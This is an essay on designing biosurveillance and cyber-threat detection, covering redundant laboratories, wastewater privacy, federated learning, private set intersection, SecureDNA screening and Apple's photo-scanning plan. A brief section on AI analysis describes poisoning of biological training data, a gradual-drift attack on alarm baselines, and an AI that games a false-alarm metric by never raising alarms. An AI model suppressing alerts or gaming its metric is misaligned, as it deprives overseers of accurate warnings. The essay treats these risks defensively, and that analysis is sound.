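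A single national laboratory can afford better equipment and apply the same methods everywhere, and a single database makes it easier to recognize a pattern across regions. But one mistake or intrusion could corrupt every result. If each region has its own laboratory, a problem at one affects only that region's results, though the laboratories don't check one another unless they test the same samples.

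Suppose a first test wrongly flags one sample in 1,000, and a second laboratory's test has the same error rate but its errors are independent of the first's. With 600 samples a day, the first test alone would produce about four false alarms a week. Requiring a positive result from both tests would cut that to about one every four and a half years. But if half the first test's errors came from a harmless bacterium that also triggered the second, there would still be about 110 false alarms a year. The second laboratory therefore needs a test that targets different genes, and preferably one from a different supplier.

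To catch a laboratory that hides positives, a second laboratory has to retest some samples that the first called negative, because confirming reported positives does not reveal hidden ones. If a corrupt laboratory hid 20 positives and the second retested a random 10 percent of the reported negatives, the retest would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one hidden positive. The person who collects each sample should divide it before either laboratory receives it, and the first laboratory should not know which samples the second will test.

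DHS estimated that three daily rounds of collection and testing for BioWatch would have cost $205 million a year instead of $85 million, or about $60 million for each extra round. Retesting a tenth of the filters might therefore cost around $6 million a year, and probably less because nobody would have to visit the samplers again.

Sending a positive filter to a second laboratory could add 12 hours, if transport and testing took as long as they did the first time. Testing both halves of every filter at the same time would avoid the delay but double the number of tests. How much the delay matters depends on the germ. GAO found that for some agents, detecting an attack after 4 hours instead of 36 would save few additional lives. While waiting for the second result, officials could alert hospitals and collect more samples but hold back mass medication.

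Separate laboratories may still depend on the same contract or software. The Wastewater Action Alliance, an advocacy group, says that a single CDC laboratory contract covered 600 sites and was due to expire in August. That would be nearly half of the sites reported in June. In Britain, a network of laboratories that investigate suspicious germs has installed its first shared analysis tool. This makes their results easier to compare, but a flaw in the tool could mislead every laboratory. At least one should therefore confirm important findings with different software.

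### AI that analyzes the results

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) already uses AI tools to examine drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict which bird flu strains might infect people. The UK government plans to add more automated detection to the Biothreats Radar. It also warns that attackers could "poison" biological data by corrupting the examples an AI system learns from.

A hypothetical attacker could falsify results to gradually raise the level of a virus that a surveillance system treats as normal. Suppose the system raises an alarm when the level reaches twice the average of the previous four weeks. The attacker could raise the reported level by 5 percent a week without setting off the alarm. After 14 weeks the reported level would have nearly doubled, and the system would treat a real rise to that level as normal. Comparing each result with a fixed baseline from an earlier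 year, as well as with recent weeks, would make this attack harder.

If developers rewarded an AI mainly for avoiding false alarms, it could score perfectly on BioWatch's data from 2003 through 2014 by never raising an alarm. Operators could test for this by secretly adding harmless samples that imitate an attack and checking whether the alert reaches the local committee. The committee should also receive positive results directly from the laboratory, so the AI cannot suppress them.

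### What the samples reveal about people

The privacy of wastewater testing depends mostly on how many people contribute to each sample. The US sites served about 80,000 people each on average in 2024. Suppose each person has a 0.1 percent chance of carrying some infection and the test is perfect. About 80 of the 80,000 people would be infected on average, so a positive result would reveal almost nothing about any one of them. A positive result would raise each person's chance of being infected to about 2 percent in a hostel with 50 residents and to 25 percent in a household of four. Repeated samples could further narrow down who was infected if someone compared the positive days with a record of who was there.

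Airports and hospitals are useful places to look for imported diseases, but they involve smaller groups. UKHSA has tested whether it is feasible to analyze wastewater from international flights, using 36 samples for PCR and 60 stored samples for metagenomic sequencing. An airline knows who was on each flight, so combining samples from several aircraft before testing would protect passengers' privacy better, but tracing an infection to its source would take longer.

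Metagenomic sequencing raises a different problem because it can also read human DNA, which can reveal ancestry, family relationships and the risk of some diseases. A PCR test for influenza copies only influenza genes, but sequencing a hospital patient's sample this way may capture enough of the patient's DNA to identify them, especially if someone can compare it with a police or genealogy database. Sewage mixes DNA from many people, which makes it much harder to reconstruct anyone's genome. Someone with a person's DNA profile might still be able to test whether that person contributed, particularly if few others did.

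UKHSA's *Pathogen genomic data sharing* describes a privacy check that the agency runs before publishing pathogen genomes. It excludes metagenomic and raw sequence data pending further work by the agency. If a hospital uploads raw data to the central platform, anyone who captures the platform also gets any human DNA sequences in the data. The hospital could reduce this risk by removing those sequences before uploading.

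Wastewater can also show what drugs people take. The UK government's strategy says the same sample could reveal "illicit or malicious chemicals" or the spread of disease in the armed forces. It also tells departments to share data unless they have a good reason not to, such as data-protection law. A citywide estimate of drug use can help a health service plan treatment without incriminating anyone, but the police could test the drain of one apartment building in the same way to decide whose home to search.

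Sharing by default makes that kind of mission creep easier, although Britain's new data brokerage service, which tracks requests for data, could help an outside overseer notice it. A legal minimum on the number of people each routine sample covers, and a requirement that the police get a warrant before testing a smaller group, would give stronger protection. Laboratories could also destroy leftover samples once they had confirmed the results, so that nobody could later search them for drugs or DNA.

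## Measuring the detection lost when data stay local

The usual argument for a central database is that separate sites would miss outbreaks or attacks that a center would catch. A designer can measure how much they would miss, which depends on the threat and on whether the sites share nothing or withhold only their raw records.

### One hundred clinics

Suppose each of a hundred clinics expects 10 cases of an illness a week, and cases then rise by 30 percent everywhere. If cases occur independently, the weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. For one clinic, that is √10, or about 3.2, so 3 extra cases amount to 0.95 standard deviations and would go unnoticed. Together, the clinics expect 1,000 cases and see 1,300. The standard deviation of the total is √1,000, or about 31.6, so the 300 extra cases amount to 9.5 standard deviations,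 an increase that would almost never occur by chance.

Pooling data also speeds up detection. If officials wait for a signal of 3 standard deviations, one clinic adding up its own cases would need about ten weeks to reach it. The combined count would typically reach it on the first day if the clinics reported daily.

None of this requires patient records. The total is 1,300 whether the center counts the records or each clinic counts its own, so weekly counts work exactly as well as a patient database for this purpose. Yes-or-no reports would work nearly as well. If each clinic reported only whether it had seen 13 or more cases, about 21 would report yes in a normal week and about 54 in the outbreak, a signal of 8 standard deviations.

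Pooling can help less than in this example because holidays and weather can push all the clinics' counts up or down together. If these shared swings are about 5 percent, the combined signal falls from 9.5 standard deviations to about 5. The total can also hide a local outbreak. If cases double at only one clinic, the signal is 3.2 standard deviations there but only 0.3 in the total, so someone has to check each clinic's count as well. *Use of Automated Ambulatory-Care Encounter Records for Detection of Acute Illness Clusters* describes an early American system that counted cases by census tract, where three to five in a day could be unusual.

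### Sharing less than a count

Some hospitals won't share even case counts, which can reveal their market share. Lyu, Rosenfeld and Wilder (2025), in *Federated epidemic surveillance*, tested a way to detect outbreaks without sharing them. Each site checks whether its own cases have risen by more than 30 percent over a recent baseline and shares only a p-value, the probability of a count at least that high if cases had not risen that much. In one method, the center converts each p-value to a number of standard deviations, adds these numbers and divides the sum by the square root of the number of sites. If a hundred clinics each had a signal of 0.95 standard deviations, the result would be 95/10, or 9.5, the same as from pooling the counts.

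Some information is lost because real sites differ in size and their counts don't follow the Poisson model exactly. Lyu and colleagues used Covid-19 data from 769 American hospitals and from insurance claims in 427 counties. They set each method so that one alert in ten was false, then measured how many of the alerts from pooled counts it reproduced.

| Data | Largest site alone | Combined p-values | Combined p-values, weighted by site size |
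|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients, weekly | 62% | 95% | 99% |
| Insurance claims, daily | 62% | 76% | 94% |

The delay was small. For hospital patients, 98 percent of the correct alerts came in the same week as the pooled alert. For claims, the better method raised 89 percent of the correct alerts within three days. Because the pooled alert is taken as the truth, these figures measure what the sites lose by keeping their counts private, not how often either system would detect a confirmed outbreak.

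### When counts are not enough

Suppose an intruder steals a contractor's password, logs in to a ministry and moves from there to a hospital. Each organization records one more login among perhaps 10,000 that day. Adding up the counts wouldn't expose him, because even if he visited a hundred such organizations, the total would rise by 100, against a normal variation of about 1,000. His path would expose him, but someone has to link individual events to see it.

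In *Entente*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much detection depends on seeing connections between organizations. Their detector maps the connections between machines in a network and looks for unlikely ones. They tested it on OpTC, a set of logs that an American defense research program recorded from 814 machines during staged attacks, and divided the machines among three simulated organizations. They scored the detector by average precision, which summarizes what share of alarms are real as the operator lowers the threshold to catch more attacks, with 1 as a perfect score. The score was 0.01 when each organization saw only connections between its own machines, and rose to 0.83 when each also saw connections to and from machines outside it.

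The organizations didn't have to share logs with one another for this, because a firewall already records both ends of each connection that crosses it. But those records show only the step directly into or out of an organization. To follow an intruder through three organizations, an investigator would have to ask the second about a particular account or address, which is a much narrower request than one for a copy of all its traffic.

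### How federated learning works

Federated learning lets sites train a shared detector without pooling their records. The standard method, federated averaging, works in rounds:

1. A central server sends every site a copy of the same model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data, which changes the model's internal numbers.
3. The sites send back the changed numbers but keep the data.
4. The server averages them, usually giving more weight to sites with more data, and sends out the result.
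5. They repeat this until the model stops improving.

Suppose a bank sees mostly stolen passwords and a hospital sees mostly ransomware. Training at each site shifts the model toward the attacks seen there, and averaging two good detectors may produce one that detects neither kind of attack well. If the sites averaged their models after every tiny adjustment, weighted by how much data each site has, the result would match pooled training. That would take constant communication, so sites usually make many adjustments between averages, and their models become less alike. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) found that accuracy fell further below the pooled model's as the sites' mixes of categories diverged.

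One remedy, FedProx, penalizes a site's model for moving too far from the shared one. In another, fine-tuning, each site trains the finished model a little longer on its own data. *OvA-LP* (2025) argues that changing how the server averages cannot fully solve the problem, because the drift begins at the sites.

### Local, federated and pooled training compared

Three recent studies give a rough idea of how much detection is lost when data stay local. The health studies use AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

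| Task | Measure | Each site alone | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting tuberculosis, six HIV clinics | AUC | 0.765 | 0.784 | 0.779 |
| Predicting death within a year, six HIV clinics | AUC | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.762 |
| Predicting success in reducing ventilator support, five intensive-care databases | Average AUC | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Detecting staged attacks in OpTC, three simulated sites | Average precision | Not reported | 0.66 with plain averaging, 0.83 with Entente | 0.70 |
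| Detecting invented connections in LANL, three simulated sites | Average precision | Not reported | 0.67 with plain averaging, 0.87 with Entente | 0.96 |

The HIV figures come from a preprint by Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026), *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*. It covers 22,234 patients in Latin America and the Caribbean. The best federated method came within 0.005 of the best pooled method on all four tasks. Small clinics gained the most from federated training, while the Haitian clinic, which had 13,456 of the patients, gained almost nothing. When the researchers divided one country's patients into artificially different groups, plain federated averaging did worse as the differences grew, and on one task each group did better with a model trained only on its own data.

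*Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* (Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap for intensive care, with scores of 0.81 for pooled training and 0.74 for federated training. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the first is calculated across all patients together and the second is an average of five separate scores. On individual databases, the pooled model scored only 0.01 to 0.05 higher than the federated one. The local models matched or beat both, so these results give no reason to pool data for this task. Both health studies test predictions about individual patients, so they are only indirect evidence about detecting outbreaks.

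On OpTC, Entente did better than the detector trained on all the data. Xu and colleagues suggest that information from distant machines may add noise. But a center that held all the data could divide it and run Entente itself, so the better result isn't an advantage of keeping data local. It shows that the pooled detector could have been improved. A study that compares a carefully tuned federated method with an ordinary pooled one will understate the detection lost.

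The high scores on LANL, a set of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, should also be read with care, because the detector in that test had to tell real connections from ones the researchers had made up. When Xu and colleagues used a different detector to look for the 749 staged attack events in the same records, the pooled version scored 0.009 and Entente scored between 0.007 and 0.009, all too low for the comparison to matter much.

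Unfamiliar attacks may be a harder test. *Developing a Transferable Federated Network Intrusion Detection System* (2025) trained detectors on one type of attack and tested them on others. The pooled detector succeeded for 13 pairs of attacks and the federated one for 5. Resampling the unbalanced data raised the federated detector's total to 22, but a fair comparison would require resampling the pooled data too.

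### Old benchmarks and misleading scores

Many intrusion studies rely on old public datasets. For example, *Federated Naive Bayes with Real Mixture of Gaussians and Institutional Governance Regularization* (Herrera Logroño, 2026) tests a new federated method on data from 2009, 2015 and 2017. The 2017 set, CIC-IDS-2017, is among the most popular. According to *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), it contains wrong labels and an unrealistic separation in time between attacks and normal traffic, and such flaws are associated with poor results in real networks. Because of the separation, a detector could score well by recognizing the time of day. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) notes that users of this family of datasets have also reported duplicated packets, incoherent timestamps and wrongly assembled connections.

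Such flaws can hide a difference between designs as well as create one. If the attacks are easy to spot, local, federated and pooled detectors will all score close to 100 percent, and a buyer might conclude that pooling adds nothing.

AUC can also be misleading when attacks are rare. The pooled detector had an AUC of 0.98 on the staged attacks in LANL, but its average precision of 0.009 means that nearly all its alarms would have been false. *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality*, a review of health studies, found average AUCs of 0.81 for federated models and 0.82 for pooled ones. None of the studies reported calibration (whether events given a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time), which an operator needs to know when choosing an alarm threshold.

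Federated training need not slow detection much. Each site runs its own copy of the finished detector, so it can raise an alarm without waiting for the center. When one site encounters an attack that is new to everyone, the other sites benefit only after the next round of training, but rounds can be frequent. Training Entente took about 2 minutes on LANL and 12 on OpTC, and on LANL the sites sent 1.94 megabytes of model updates instead of 65 gigabytes of logs. Xu and colleagues ran all the sites on one workstation, and they expect that giving each site its own machine would shorten the training but add communication overhead.

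### Poisoned contributions

A compromised site can send the center false information. In the clinic example, one clinic that reported 300 imaginary cases would create a signal as large as the national outbreak. Hiding a real outbreak would be much harder, since a clinic can withhold only its own 13 or so cases. The center can limit false alarms by counting at most 30 cases from any clinic, so one false report adds only about 0.6 standard deviations to the total. An intruder who controlled ten clinics could still add 6.3 standard deviations, and might need to exploit only one flaw if all ten used the same reporting software.

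False model updates are harder to recognize, because nobody can tell what a detector will miss by looking at the thousands of numbers in an update. Xu and colleagues simulated an intruder who controls one of four sites. He adds his planned connections to that site's training data so that the detector learns to treat them as normal, then multiplies the site's update by up to 100 so that it outweighs the others. Their defense shrinks any update above a fixed size before averaging. On LANL, about 9 percent of the malicious connections escaped detection with the defense, compared with up to 41 percent without it. The most extreme updates made training fail completely when the defense was absent. On OpTC, 13 to 18 percent escaped even with the defense.

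These results cover one kind of attack by one site. They don't show what happens if several sites collude, or if an intruder keeps each update just under the limit for months. The low figure for LANL is also not very reassuring, because the detector's precision is so poor that it catches most attacks only by raising a great many false alarms.

A compromised site can also poison a central database by uploading false records, but analysts there can examine a suspicious record and compare it with others. The server in a federated system receives only each site's update, and cryptography that hides the update from the server makes checking even harder. Sites can instead add random noise to protect the people in their data, but this weakens detection. On OpTC, light noise reduced Entente's average precision from 0.83 to 0.75, and a stricter version reduced it to 0.24.

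### A test to run before approving a central database

Measuring the lost detection requires pooling some data, which is awkward if the question is whether to allow pooling. A few sites could lend old records for a fixed period to an independent tester, who would be legally required to delete them afterward.

1. **Describe the threat.** Write down whether it would appear as a rise in a total, an unusual event at one site or a chain of events across several. If a total is enough, compare shared counts with pooled records first, because there may be no loss to measure.
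2. **Build every serious alternative.** Include local detection, shared counts or p-values, federated learning, and requests to other sites about particular events. Tune the pooled system as carefully as the rest, and let it use the federated method too.
3. **Use recent data and real site boundaries.** Train on earlier months and test on later ones. Dividing one large dataset at random makes the sites too alike and hides the main weakness of federated learning.
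4. **Add simulated attacks or outbreaks to the real data.** Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, added 310 simulated outbreaks to real daily counts from Seattle. Vary the size, and put some at one site and some at all of them. Give each design the same set, because if one design catches 90 percent of 310 outbreaks and another catches 85 percent of a different 310, the gap could be chance.
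5. **Allow each design the same total number of false alarms.** Jackson, Baer and their coauthors compared methods at a fixed rate of one alert per hundred days. If a hundred clinics each had that rate, investigators would face an alarm every day, compared with three or four a year from a single center.
6. **Measure the delay as well as the share detected.** *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* compares the time of the first automatic alarm with the time when a blood test on a patient would have revealed the attack anyway. An alarm that comes after the blood test adds nothing.
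7. **Repeat the test with compromised sites.** Try one and then several, and include false data sent to the central database.
8. **Convert the gap into missed events.** Officials should decide beforehand how large a gap would justify the database. If pooling catches 95 percent of serious intrusions and the best alternative catches 93 percent, a country with 20 such intrusions a year would miss one more every two and a half years without the database.

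## Screening for threats without pooling private data

Some threats show up only when organizations compare particular records, such as a stolen account that appears in two ministries' logs. Cryptography lets them make some of these comparisons without showing each other the records. A center can also screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences without being able to read the orders. But somebody still decides what the center searches for, and hiding the data doesn't limit that choice.

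### Three ways to compute on hidden data

**Private set intersection** lets two parties find the items that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Suppose two ministries each keep a list of internet addresses used to attack them. Exchanging hashes of the addresses would not hide them, because there are only about 4.3 billion addresses in the older IPv4 format, and a computer can hash them all and look for matches.

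Instead, each ministry chooses a secret number and uses it as an exponent. In a toy version, both ministries hold an address that their software converts to 3. The first ministry's secret is 7, the second's is 5, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The first ministry calculates 3⁷, which leaves 2, and sends the 2 to the second, which raises it to the 5th power and gets 9. The second calculates 3⁵, which leaves 13, and sends the 13 to the first, which raises it to the 7th power and also gets 9. The order of the exponents doesn't matter, so a shared address always produces the same final number. Real systems use numbers so large that working backward to the secrets is impractical. A ministry could still cheat by putting every possible address on its own list, so the system must limit how many items each side can submit.

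In an **oblivious pseudorandom function**, a server applies a secret key to an input that it cannot see. Suppose the client's input is 3, the server's key is 5, and every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. The client blinds the input by raising it to a random power, here 7, and sends the result, 2. The server raises 2 to the 5th power and returns 9. The client removes its own exponent by raising 9 to the 8th power, which gives 13. This works because powers repeat every 11 steps in this example, and 7 × 8 is one more than a multiple of 11. Applying the key directly to 3 would also give 13, but the server saw only the 2, which any other allowed input could have produced with a different random power. The client never learns the key, so it needs the server's help to test guesses, and the server can limit how often it responds.

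**Secure aggregation** lets several servers compute a total without seeing the individual numbers. Suppose three hospitals have 12, 7 and 15 cases of an illness, and every addition keeps only the last three digits. Each hospital splits its count into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends one to each of two servers. Each server adds the three numbers it receives, and the two sums add up to the total, 34.

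| | Sent to server A | Sent to server B | Sum without the thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with 12 cases | 903 | 109 | 12 |
| Hospital with 7 cases | 250 | 757 | 7 |
| Hospital with 15 cases | 611 | 404 | 15 |
| Server's total | 764 | 270 | 34 |

Neither server can work out a hospital's count alone, but the two could do it by combining what they received. An operator could also find a hospital's count by requesting the total with and without that hospital and subtracting.

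### How SecureDNA checks an order

Laboratories buy custom DNA by sending a company the sequence they want as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, voluntarily screen an estimated 80 percent of the world's orders, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026). Screening compares each order with a list of hazards, and the owners of both want to keep them private, because the order may be a trade secret and the list could help someone choose a weapon or avoid detection.

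Baum and his coauthors designed SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss foundation, to make the comparison without revealing either. It works in five steps:

1. The company's own computer cuts the order into overlapping windows. If a window is 42 letters long, the first covers letters 1 to 42 and the next covers letters 2 to 43, so an order of 1,000 letters gives 959 windows.
2. The computer blinds each window with a random exponent and sends it to several key servers.
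3. Each key server applies its share of a secret key. The company's computer combines the results and removes the blinding, which leaves a keyed fingerprint of the window.
4. The company sends the fingerprints to a database server, which compares them with fingerprints of the hazard list made with the same key.
5. The database server reports any match and returns a signed, dated receipt for the version of the list it used. If there is a match and the customer has no authorization, the company refuses the order.

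Several servers can together apply a key that none of them holds. In the toy example, suppose one server has 2 and another has 3, which add up to the key 5. Each raises the blinded value 2 to the power of its share, giving 4 and 8. Multiplying these gives 32, which leaves a remainder of 9, as before. SecureDNA uses a version in which any k of n servers are enough, for example three of five, and it changes the shares regularly. To steal the key in that example, a thief would have to break into three servers between changes.

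| Participant | What it learns |
|---|---|
| DNA company | The order, which the customer sent, and whether any part matches the list |
| One key server | How many windows the company submitted, but not what they contain |
| Database server | The order's length, which list entries matched, and possibly whether two orders share a passage |
| Enough key servers working together | The key, which would let them decode any fingerprints they obtained |

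The protection depends on keeping the key servers independent. An earlier version of the paper (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype whose three key servers all ran on Amazon's cloud under the developers' control. Splitting the key among them would have stopped someone who broke into one server, but probably not someone who took over the developers' Amazon account.

Some laboratories need dangerous sequences, for example to develop vaccines. A laboratory's biosafety officer can sign a digital exemption for particular sequences. To use the exemption, a researcher also needs a physical security key or a one-time code. When someone uses an exemption for a publicly known hazard, SecureDNA notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal department.

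### Speed, errors and locally run software

Encryption adds little delay. In the prototype, the company's computer handled about 1,100 letters a second on each processor core, so an order of 1,000 letters would take around a second. The central servers could screen 10 billion letters a year for about $8,000, or 80 cents per million letters.

The developers also screened 67 million letters of DNA from past orders to companies in the United States, Europe and China. SecureDNA would have refused 0.41 percent of the genes. Baum and colleagues report no random false alarms, because every refused gene came from a listed hazard or a close relative of one. Relatives accounted for nearly two-fifths of the refusals. Nearly all of these relatives could cause disease in people or animals, unlike the harmless bacteria behind most of BioWatch's alerts, but a customer with a harmless purpose would still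 have needed an exemption.

Many companies instead run screening software on their own computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared six tools, including SecureDNA and SeqScreen, a program that NIST installed locally. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 999 DNA fragments, each 200 letters long, half of them from regulated germs. Every tool caught at least 95 percent of the dangerous fragments and classified at least 97 percent of all fragments correctly. These results don't suggest that hiding the orders substantially weakens detection. However, NIST chose clear cases, and the tools' developers helped write the paper.

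Of the dangerous fragments, 43 were missed by at least one tool, and 33 of the 500 harmless ones were flagged by at least one. Usually only one tool disagreed with NIST, and a majority vote classified all 999 correctly. A company could therefore benefit from running several tools and having an expert review any disagreement. Most disagreements arose because the tools defined a dangerous sequence differently or used different matching methods. For example, one tool classified a fragment as harmless because it belonged to a gene that many bacteria use for ordinary metabolism.

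| Count | Locally run software with its own list | SecureDNA |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to capture | An intruder can read one company's orders and list | An intruder at the database cannot read orders, but could approve dangerous ones from every company |
| Resistance to misuse by the state | Each company can inspect its list and reject a change | One hidden change affects every company |
| Threats detected | Hazards in the orders that one company receives | The same hazards, and patterns across companies if most of them take part |

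Neither arrangement catches everything, because determined people can evade screening and some makers of DNA don't screen at all. The list also needs frequent updates as scientists discover new hazards, and Baum and colleagues expect AI tools for designing proteins to make such lists gradually less effective. A central list is easier to keep current, and the receipt lets a company prove which version it used.

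### Weaknesses outside the cryptography

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined the parts of SecureDNA that surround the cryptography and found that its servers could not reliably verify which company they were communicating with. A corrupt key server could therefore query the list while posing as an honest company. The researchers built a working demonstration but considered the risk low, partly because an attacker would first need to control a server or trick a company into connecting to a false one. SecureDNA fixed the flaw in version 1.1.0 by changing about five lines of code.

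Other weaknesses are harder to fix. The SecureDNA Foundation issues the root certificates that establish who may take part, and it releases the software. Someone who took control of the foundation could misuse either power, much as intruders used SolarWinds' updates, even if every key server remained honest. A corrupt database server could also falsely report that a dangerous order matched nothing. Baum and colleagues suggest running three copies of the database and accepting the majority's answer, which would protect against one corrupt copy.

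SecureDNA also monitors for suspicious queries, using software that it has not published. Sherman and colleagues learned this only from talking to its team. They accept that monitoring helps, but argue that it is expensive to sustain and that nobody can be sure staff will keep doing it properly. In their 2026 conference slides, they still call SecureDNA the most promising screening system.

### Apple's plan to check photographs

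In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse as users uploaded them to iCloud. Like SecureDNA, Apple had two secrets to protect. Users expected their photographs to stay private, and nobody could hand out a readable database of abuse images. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes a form of private set intersection with a threshold.

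Bellare explains in *Alternative Security Proof of Apple PSI System* that the images stayed with child-protection organizations, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, and Apple held only fingerprints of them. Apple would blind the fingerprints and put them on every iPhone. When a user uploaded a photo, a program called NeuralHash would calculate a fingerprint from its main features, and the phone would attach an encrypted "safety voucher". Neither the user nor the phone could tell whether the photo matched.

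Apple's servers could open vouchers only if the number of matching photos exceeded a threshold, and then only the vouchers for the matching photos, which Apple's staff would review. Phones would also send decoy matches to make the true number uncertain below the threshold. Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI* objects that Apple never said how much uncertainty the decoys would create.

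The threshold also protects against false accusations. Suppose each innocent photo has a one-in-a-million chance of matching by accident and a user uploads 10,000. The chance of at least one false match is about 1 percent, but the chance of at least five is about one in 1.2 trillion. Apple claimed a false-positive rate of one in a trillion for its own threshold, according to *Apple’s CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021). My figures assume that errors are independent, which they might not be. If someone took ten nearly identical photos, one accidental match could easily become ten.

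Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), several of whom had opposed key escrow in *Keys Under Doormats*, argue in *Bugs in our Pockets* that scanning on users' devices can fail, that people can evade it and that governments or others can abuse it. They say it would create serious risks for everyone while giving the police doubtful help. They also reject the claim that doing part of the scanning on the device makes it safer. One of them, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, also helped design SecureDNA, so a person can evidently oppose Apple's kind of scanning without opposing all private matching. A DNA company has to read an order to make it, whereas Apple would have made people's own phones search their photos.

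Apple responded with a document explaining the system's layers of protection, as SlashGear's *Apple CSAM Detection Failsafe System Explained* reports. Apple promised to use only fingerprints that at least two child-protection organizations under different governments had supplied, and to publish a fingerprint of the whole list so people could check that their phones had the same list. It also said it would refuse government demands to search for anything else. Apple postponed the system that September and later dropped it, according to *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*.

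### Who decides what is on the list

In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, a favorable review that Apple published, the cryptographer Benny Pinkas writes that Apple's system could reveal nothing about images other than those of child abuse. The cryptography guarantees this only for images that are not on the list the system checks against. If someone added photographs of a banned protest leaflet to that list, the system would also find people who had those photographs. Their phones could not detect the change, because the blinding that hides the listed abuse images from users would hide the leaflet too. The contact-tracing protocol DP-3T also matched data on phones, but against patients' keys that anyone could read.

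Apple's reviewers might have noticed the leaflets and refused to report their owners, but only if Apple was free to refuse. Britain's secret notice about encrypted backups shows that a government can order a company to provide access and forbid it to disclose the order.

Misuse of SecureDNA's list would be easier to notice. If a government added a harmless gene from a foreign company's crop, customers would complain when they could not buy it, and the DNA company could check the refusal against the order. A corrupt database server could instead record the match and report that the order was clear. The record would normally identify the DNA company but not the customer, so the government would still have to get the customer's name from the company.

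A public commitment to the list, like the fingerprints that certificate logs publish, can make secret changes harder. Phones or DNA companies can use it to check that nobody has given one city or customer a special list. SecureDNA's receipts could support such a check, but a receipt for an agreed version doesn't show that the list's contents are proper. SecureDNA also changes its key and some of its entries regularly, which changes the stored fingerprints even if the hazards stay the same. A useful commitment would have to cover the original list and the rules for processing it, so that an auditor could reproduce the result.

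Requiring several organizations to approve each image is a direct check on what goes on the list. Suppose three organizations each know 70 percent of the images that belong on it, independently of one another. If two particular organizations had to agree, the list would cover 49 percent of those images, while accepting any two of the three would raise that to 78 percent. The organizations could use private set intersection to find the images they have in common without exchanging the rest. But if they all copy entries from the same police database, one corrupt officer could get an image approved by all three.

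Auditors can check the list itself, but if they check only a small sample, they are likely to miss small abuses. If 100 of 100,000 entries are improper, an auditor who inspects 3,000 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one entry is improper, the chance is 3 percent. An owner who wants to find a particular dissident may need only a few entries, so auditors should check every addition and the written reason for it.

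### Lists that have to stay secret

Publishing a hazard list in full would make it much easier to control, but could also help attackers. SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that secrecy was not very important except for a few newly discovered hazards, because public documents already describe most known ones. Sherman and colleagues considered secrecy important, partly because knowing which variants the system looks for would help someone avoid it.

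A designer could publish the names of publicly regulated germs and the reasons for listing them, while auditors checked the detailed sequences. New hazards could go on a much smaller secret list with stricter rules. Baum and colleagues (2024) suggest that eventually only the scientist who reports such a hazard and one approved curator might know what it is. That would limit leaks but also let one dishonest curator add almost anything. Instead, an emergency entry added by one curator could expire after two weeks unless a second curator from another country confirmed it.

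Deciding what belongs on the list may also require more judgment in future. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the US standard would shift on October 13 from whether a sequence resembles a listed hazard to what the sequence does, and that the promised guidance had not yet appeared. Screening by function could catch dangers that a list of names would miss, but an outsider would find it harder to tell a mistaken entry from an abusive one. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that requiring screening for access to the American market could lead companies elsewhere to adopt it, which would give whoever defines the American hazards some influence over foreign laboratories.

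Even test results can be sensitive. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organization: by 2030, 90 percent of DNA companies should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want "strategic ambiguity", meaning public information should not help anyone identify the companies that might fail. A regulator could publish the overall pass rate, the number of secret entries and the number of refusals customers successfully appealed, but name the failing companies only to inspectors who can make those companies improve.

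## Limiting the uses of national cyber sensors and bulk collection

A government that copies network traffic to find hackers can later search the same copies for something else. Legislatures and courts have tried to prevent this with rules governing purpose, storage, approval, record-keeping, inspection and expiry. Figures published by the United States about one of its programs show which rules affected what investigators did.

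### EINSTEIN: from traffic records to blocking

EINSTEIN is the American counterpart to the sensors that CSE runs on Canada's federal networks. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built it for civilian agencies in three stages.

| Stage | What it did | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| EINSTEIN 1, from 2003 | Recorded which addresses communicated, when and how much, but not the content | General laws of 2002 on homeland security and federal computer security |
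| EINSTEIN 2, from 2008 | Compared the content of traffic with signatures and saved what matched | A presidential directive, with warnings on employees' login screens |
| EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, from 2013 | Blocked hostile emails and web domains through agencies' internet providers | At first the same, then a 2015 law |

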